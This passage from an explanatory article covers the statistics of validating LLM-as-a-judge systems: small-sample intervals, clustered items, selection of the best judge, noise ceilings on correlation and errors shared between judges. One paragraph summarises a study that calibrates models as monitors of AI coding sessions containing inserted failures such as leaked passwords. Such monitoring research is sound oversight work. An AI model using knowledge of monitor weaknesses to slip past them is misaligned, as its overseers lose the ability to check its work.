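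The ten-answer example shows one reason. If a probability above 0.5 counts as a verdict of "faulty", the alternative judge is right about nine of the ten answers. The standard interval for its accuracy runs from 71% to 109%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. If the judge had been right about all ten, the interval would have had zero width, even though ten correct verdicts don't prove that it never makes a mistake.

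Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacement intervals for a single accuracy. The *Wilson interval* calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy, rather than from the observed accuracy, and keeps the values compatible with the data. For nine correct out of ten, it runs from 60% to 98%. The *Bayesian* method treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. With S correct out of N, the updated probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N - S. For nine out of ten, the middle 95% of this distribution runs from 59% to 98%. Both methods take one line of code, and both give a lower limit of 84% for 20 correct out of 20.

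Comparing two judges on the same items is harder. The reference judge is right about eight of the ten answers, and the alternative judge is right about the same eight and also D. A bootstrap only redraws answers from the sample, so it never draws one that only the reference judge gets right. Its interval for the alternative judge's advantage therefore runs from 0 to 30 percentage points, even though ten answers are too few to rule out that the alternative judge is worse.

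For this case, Bowyer and colleagues draw 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation between the judges' results. They weight each combination by how well it fits the observed counts, then take the middle 95% of the weighted differences in accuracy. In their simulations, every non-Bayesian method had poor coverage in small samples of paired results, while this one had good coverage.

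Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, but found that this paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items. This is probably because fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit the data as the number of items grows, so the result depends on only a few of them. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, because false positives are hardest to control around that size without losing power.

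Bowyer and colleagues tested yes-or-no results and quantities calculated from them, so their numbers don't apply directly to Brier scores or Spearman correlations. But bootstrap intervals are also too narrow for small samples of probabilities. In the example, the 95% bootstrap interval for the average difference between the judges' probabilities was about -0.12 to 0.07, practically the same as the 90% interval from the t-distribution. The 95% interval from the t-distribution was wider, at -0.14 to 0.09.

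This is a problem for Spearman correlation, because Evans recommends the bootstrap to anyone who has the raw data. With 40 items or more, a researcher can compute both the bootstrap interval and the formula-based one and report the wider. With ten, neither interval deserves much trust, and the table of scores is the most useful thing to publish.

### Items that belong together

All these calculations assume independent items. If the items come in groups of m, such as several answers to one question, with a correlation of c within each group, n items carry about as much information as n/(1 + (m - 1)c) independent ones. With four answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, a Brier comparison planned for 216 independent items would need about 410.

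A common correction is the *clustered standard error*. The researcher adds a term to the squared standard error:

(1/N²) × Σ(yᵢ - ȳ)(yⱼ - ȳ)

In this formula y is an item's result, ȳ is the average of all N results, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If items in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

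The correction needs many groups to work. Suppose again that answers A to E in the example came from one question and F to J from another. The clustered standard error of the difference in Brier score is 0.024, smaller than the ordinary one of 0.037, even though ten answers to two questions can't be more informative than ten answers to ten questions. Two groups are too few to estimate how similar the items within a group are. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, clustered standard errors also gave the wrong coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every size.

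When several AI systems respond to the same prompts, each item also belongs to two groups, one for its system and one for its prompt. Deutsch and colleagues studied data like this using automatic scores for summaries. They split the systems and the input texts in half, computed a 95% interval for a system-level correlation on one half and checked whether it contained the correlation observed on the other. Across three datasets, it did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the texts, and 82% to 98% of the time when they resampled both texts and systems. The correlation in the second half has its own random error, so even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time. Resampling only the texts therefore gave intervals that were clearly too narrow, while resampling both gave intervals that were adequate or slightly too wide. A team that checks a judge on transcripts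 from three AI systems and then uses it on a fourth faces the same uncertainty about systems.

### Picking the best of many judges

When a researcher tries many judges and reports the best one's result, that result is usually too high, because the judge won partly on quality and partly by happening to suit these items.

The effect can be large. Suppose a researcher tested 11 judges on 40 transcripts, and each judge had a true Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the human scores. If the judges' estimation errors were independent, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.85, close to the 0.86 that Opus achieved. The errors aren't independent, since all the judges score the same transcripts against the same labels. If the errors correlated at 0.5, the highest measured correlation would typically be about 0.83.

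Luck is unlikely to explain all of Opus's lead. On the Fisher scale, the gap between Opus and Sonnet is about three times the average gap between first and second place among 11 equally good judges with independent errors. If the judges shared some errors, that average gap would be even smaller. But 0.86 probably somewhat overestimates how well Opus would do on new transcripts.

The cleanest remedy is to choose the judge on one set of items and report its result on another. This also applies to choosing prompts and score thresholds, since each version tried on the test items is another candidate. Machine learning researchers routinely separate items this way for models, but according to Arawjo, tools that rely on AI judges rarely separate the items used to adjust a judge from those used to validate it.

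With 40 labelled items, a split leaves only 20 for the final estimate, and an observed correlation of 0.8 would have an interval from 0.50 to 0.93. A researcher who can't label more can use all the items by repeating the selection inside a bootstrap. In each round, the researcher picks the best judge on the items drawn and records its correlation on the items not drawn, about 37% of them. The average over many rounds estimates how well a judge chosen this way does on new items. It corrects for the optimism of choosing and testing a judge on the same items, but with 40 items it is still imprecise, because each round tests the chosen judge on only about 15.

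## Why can good judges disagree and poor judges agree?

With thousands of items, a researcher can measure the correlation between two judges precisely and still not know what it means. Noise in the judges' scores may cap the correlation at 0.75, even if their underlying opinions are identical. A correlation of 0.93 may be due in large part to mistakes that both judges make.

### How noise lowers a correlation

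A judge that scores the same item twice may give two different scores. Each score is the average the judge would give over many runs, plus noise that changes from run to run. A judge's *reliability*, R, is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from differences between those averages and not from noise. It also equals the correlation to expect between two runs on the same items. (Murphy's "reliability", one part of the Brier score, is a different quantity.)

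The psychologist Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, worked out in 1904 how noise affects a correlation. Independent noise widens the spread of each judge's scores but adds nothing to what the judges have in common, so the correlation shrinks:

observed correlation = noise-free correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

The noise-free correlation can't exceed 1, so the highest observed correlation to expect is √(R₁ × R₂). For reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, that is √0.56, or about 0.75. If these two judges correlate at 0.60, dividing by that maximum gives a noise-free correlation of about 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

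The correlation in a small sample can exceed the ceiling by chance. The Spearman correlation in the ten-answer example is 0.855, but its interval runs from 0.39 to 0.97, so it is consistent with a ceiling of 0.75. The formula assumes that the judges' noise is independent, and it is only approximate for ranks.

Human references can be much noisier than AI judges. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares AI judges with workers' ratings, averaged by occupation. When the researchers randomly split each occupation's raters in half, the two halves' averages correlated at only 0.049. The estimated reliability of the full averages was 0.093, so even an error-free score would correlate with them at only about 0.30. The researchers stress that this ceiling depends on their assumptions.

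Noise doesn't fully explain every low correlation, though. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe places look correlated with people's ratings at 0.262. Correcting for noise in the ratings raises this to only about 0.36, so most of the disagreement has another cause.

### Rerunning the reference judge

When the reference judge is a model, a researcher can measure its reliability by running it twice and correlating the scores. The alternative judge's correlation with the reference judge can then be compared with that figure. If two runs of the reference judge correlate at 0.80 and the alternative judge correlates with it at 0.78, switching judges changes the scores hardly more than rerunning the reference judge would. An alternative judge with less noise can even correlate with the reference judge more strongly than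 two runs of the reference judge correlate with each other. If its scores had no noise and matched the reference judge's average over many runs, it would correlate with a single run at √0.80, or about 0.89.

Averaging several runs of the reference judge makes the comparison more sensitive. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of k runs:

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k - 1)R)

With R = 0.80, an average of four runs has a reliability of 0.94. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses two ceilings for human ratings that also suit this case: how well a typical rater matches the average of the others, and how well a perfect, noise-free predictor would match the average. Here, one further run of the reference judge would correlate with the four-run average at about 0.87, and a noise-free copy at 0.97. An alternative judge at 0.87 therefore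 matches the average as well as another run of the reference judge would.

Measurements of judges' consistency vary widely, partly because of the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the least random setting, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found an average test-retest reliability of 0.94 for 16 judges on one set of paired responses and 0.91 on a harder set. At temperature 0.7, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 open models score each response ten times. The most consistent models gave their own most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%.

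Averages can also hide a few very unstable items. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick the better of two good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the model's majority verdict. The median rate per question was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight questions where the rate was over 20%. It took a majority vote over 11 runs to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. Yagubyan randomized the order of the responses, so some of this inconsistency may reflect a preference for one position.

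Rerunning a judge with the same prompt also doesn't show how the prompt's wording affects the verdict. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Researchers need to vary the wording as well if they want to know how much the reference judge's results depend on such details.

The reliability estimate used as a yardstick must come from the same responses as the comparison, because reliability rises when the responses vary more. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows this with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the responses. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, simulated KR-20 values ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the responses varied. KR-20 was 0.522 on real verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.523 on error-free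 verdicts for the same responses, so it mostly reflected variation among the responses rather than the judge's reliability.

### Why repeated scoring leaves bias in place

Suppose a judge's probabilities are too high by 0.10 on every item and also vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. If we average k runs, the expected squared distance from the correct probability is 0.10² + 0.10²/k. That is 0.020 for one run, 0.0125 for four and 0.0101 for a hundred. Averaging more runs shrinks the error from noise toward zero but doesn't reduce the 0.010 that comes from bias.

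Bias can vary from item to item. If a judge misreads one answer in the same way in every run, the reliability calculation includes the mistake in the signal. A judge can therefore be highly reliable and often wrong. Norman and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. When it compared two responses in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time, although an unbiased judge would favour neither. On the harder set of items, its Cohen's kappa with the correct labels was only 0.29.

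Zhu found a one-sided error in Haiku's verdicts too. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the checklist points that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. A second judge with the same leniency would agree closely with Haiku.

### When two judges share their errors

For two hypothetical judges, quality accounts for half the variance in each judge's scores, polished formatting for 40%, and the judge's own noise for 10%. If formatting is unrelated to quality, the judges correlate with each other at 0.90 but with quality at only √0.5, or 0.71. If the 40% came instead from separate quirks in each judge, the judges would be just as accurate but correlate with each other at only 0.50. In general, when two judges' errors are independent, their correlation with each other is the product of their correlations with the truth.

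In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), sixteen models scored 2,904 records of AI coding sessions for severity on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had inserted failures, such as leaked passwords, into the records. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest Spearman correlation with the reference scores, at 0.90. Its correlation with Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.93. If the two models' errors were independent and the reference had no errors, that figure should have been no higher than 0.90 × 0.90, or 0.81.

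Errors in the reference could also explain the gap. If the reference scores correlated at 0.93 with the true severity, and each Claude model's scores at 0.96, the same three correlations would result without any shared error between the Claude models. But the residuals, the differences between the reference scores and each judge's scores, point to shared errors within families. The residuals correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Gemini models had no comparable pattern. Errors in the reference affect every judge's residuals, so they can't easily produce a difference between families.

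Apollo Research calls circularity the study's most important caveat. The reference scores came from a pipeline of several language models that knew which failure had been inserted. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their intuition in 99 of 100 cases. But a judge still scores well by agreeing with the pipeline, even where the pipeline is wrong. A Brier score computed on the reference judge's verdicts has the same weakness.

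Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which response was better in 400 pairs with known labels. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Across a larger group of leading models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones.

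Part of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels, because an accurate judge is marked wrong on every mislabelled item. If 3% of labels were wrong and the judges made independent errors on 5% of items, their measured errors would still correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference, but they tested small open models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

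The earlier formula for items that belong together also applies to judges. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges count as n / (1 + (n - 1)ρ) independent ones. Two judges whose errors correlate at 0.56 count as about 1.3. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses the same formula and gets 2.2 for a panel of nine. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would almost never have produced even one such item. In about half of these shared mistakes, the judges chose the label "contradiction".

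A judge can also share errors with the system it is judging. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflates the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own provider. Two judges from one family could therefore agree on a ranking that favours other models in that family.

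### Agreement on surface features

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes an investor presentation for a tutoring company in China. Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 and praised its format and growth figures. Neither objected that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

To find out how common this is, Song and colleagues told three judges to recall relevant knowledge, consider their own likely biases and write scoring criteria before giving a score. The average correlation between the judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for texts by DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for texts by Qwen3-235B. They conclude that much of the original agreement came from surface features such as formatting and fluency.

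The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, since judges that write their own criteria may disagree because they are measuring different things. Song and colleagues found that sharing only the names of the scoring criteria restored 62% of the total agreement between judges. Two judges with the same detailed instructions will therefore agree partly because of the instructions, and if those leave out something important, both judges are likely to miss it.

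### What a second judge added in Han and Kim's study

Han and Kim tested directly whether agreement between judges makes a conclusion more trustworthy. Their five judges saw each of the 4,000 pairs of responses in both orders, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. They had predicted that the judges would have low agreement with single human votes but would still rank the nine systems much as people did, with a median Kendall's tau above 0.8.

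| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Same verdict in three runs | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 100% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 94% | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 85% | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 87% | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 81% | 7 of 14 |

The last column covers the 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in the human votes. It gives the number of pairs where a judge found the same winner, out of those where it found a clear one.

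Agreement on single votes was low, as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67. Nine systems make 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means two pairs are in the wrong order and a tau of 0.17 means 15 are. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than either of the best judges had alone.

In the replication test described earlier, which used the three cheap judges (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite), adding a second judge raised average precision from 80% to 90%, but only by removing Luna's mistakes. Using Luna to check Haiku lowered precision from 96% to 88% and coverage, the share of pairs with a conclusion, from 100% to 35%, because Luna confirmed only seven of Haiku's 22 correct conclusions, along with its one wrong conclusion.

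Collecting more verdicts wouldn't have corrected Luna's results. Han and Kim counted how many verdicts a judge needed to find the human winner in at least 95% of random samples. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the 23 pairs, often fewer than the number of human votes needed. Luna missed the 95% threshold on 16 pairs even at the largest sample sizes tested, up to 100 verdicts.

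The three cheap judges also tended to disagree with the same human votes. On the 2,351 comparisons where each chose a winner, all three went against the human vote 15.8% of the time, whereas we would expect 3.5% if their disagreements were independent. This looks like shared bias, but three good judges would also all disagree with an unusual voter, and we can't distinguish the two explanations with only one vote per comparison. A second independent vote on even some of the comparisons would show how often voters disagree with one another.

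Averages over many votes give some evidence for both. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about the 23 pairs of systems, so voters' individual quirks probably explain much of the 15.8%. But all five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, by 0.03 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random voting can't easily explain a difference in one direction over hundreds of comparisons.

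The replication result is fragile because it depends on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, although they say the reason was logistical. The human votes measure preference, not correctness, so Opus and Sonnet may have agreed with voters less often because they gave more weight to correctness than to presentation, but the study didn't test this explanation.

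### Items with more than one defensible rating

Good judges can also disagree when an item has no single right rating. Suppose two judges both think that 30 of 100 comments are toxic on one reading and harmless on another. If they must label each comment toxic or harmless, and for these comments one always picks toxic and the other always picks harmless, they will disagree on all 30 even though they interpret each one the same way.

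*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. It proves that this information generally can't be recovered when each rater must pick one answer. For example, if half the raters call a comment toxic, they may all find both answers reasonable, or half may accept only "toxic" and the other half only "harmless".

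The researchers had eight language models rate items from 11 tasks in both ways. The models differed greatly in how they settled unclear cases. When a model had to choose and called a summary not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

These differences can change the judges' ranking. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's forced answers best, and Mistral Small came seventh of eight. When the comparison allowed for several reasonable answers, Mistral Small came first, and Sonnet's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The human raters in these datasets had given only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. They repeated the analysis for a range of assumptions. The study shows that relying on forced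 answers can lead to choosing the wrong judge, but not how often this happens.

The simplest solution, where possible, is to add an option such as "depends on the reading" and tell raters when to use it. For data that already has forced labels, Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items worked almost as well as knowing exactly how raters settle unclear cases.

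### What a researcher can infer without outcomes

If every item has one right verdict, two judges who give different yes-or-no verdicts on an item can't both be right. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 100% minus half their disagreement rate. DeepSeek and Qwen disagreed on 7.2% of the verdicts in *ARE-bench*, so their average accuracy was at most 96.4%. Agreement doesn't show that judges are accurate, because both can be wrong about the same items.

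In the ten-answer example, with a cut-off of 0.5, the judges disagree only about answer D. Someone who checked just D would find the reference judge's mistake but miss the error in answer H, which both judges overlooked.

A researcher can still screen for unreliable judges by rerunning them and reversing the order of paired responses. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ranked models by how consistent their preferences stayed when the order changed. The rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.80 and 0.89 with two benchmarks that use labels, so consistency is a useful sign of a good judge. However, a judge that always prefers polished writing would also pass this test.

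To find shared errors, someone has to label items on which the judges agree. Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts on 1,000 answers and disagree on 100. A researcher picks 50 of the disagreements and 50 of the agreements at random and has people label them. The alternative judge is right in 30 of the 50 disagreements, and both judges are wrong in two of the 50 agreements. Weighting each group by its size gives:

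- alternative judge: 0.1 × 30/50 + 0.9 × 48/50 = 92.4% accurate
- reference judge: 0.1 × 20/50 + 0.9 × 48/50 = 90.4% accurate

Only the disagreements can show which judge is better, and a 30-to-20 split is too close to even to settle it (two-sided p = 0.20). Each judge's accuracy depends much more on the agreements, which make up 90% of the answers. Two errors in 50 are compatible with a shared error rate from about 1% to 13%.

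A researcher who only has to choose between the judges should therefore label mostly items the judges disagree on. Labeling a random sample of the items they agree on is most useful for checking whether that agreement can be trusted. At least two people need to label each item without seeing either judge's verdict, and they need to be able to mark more than one answer as reasonable. Otherwise, the new labels could have the same problems as Han and Kim's single votes and Guerdan and colleagues' forced answers.
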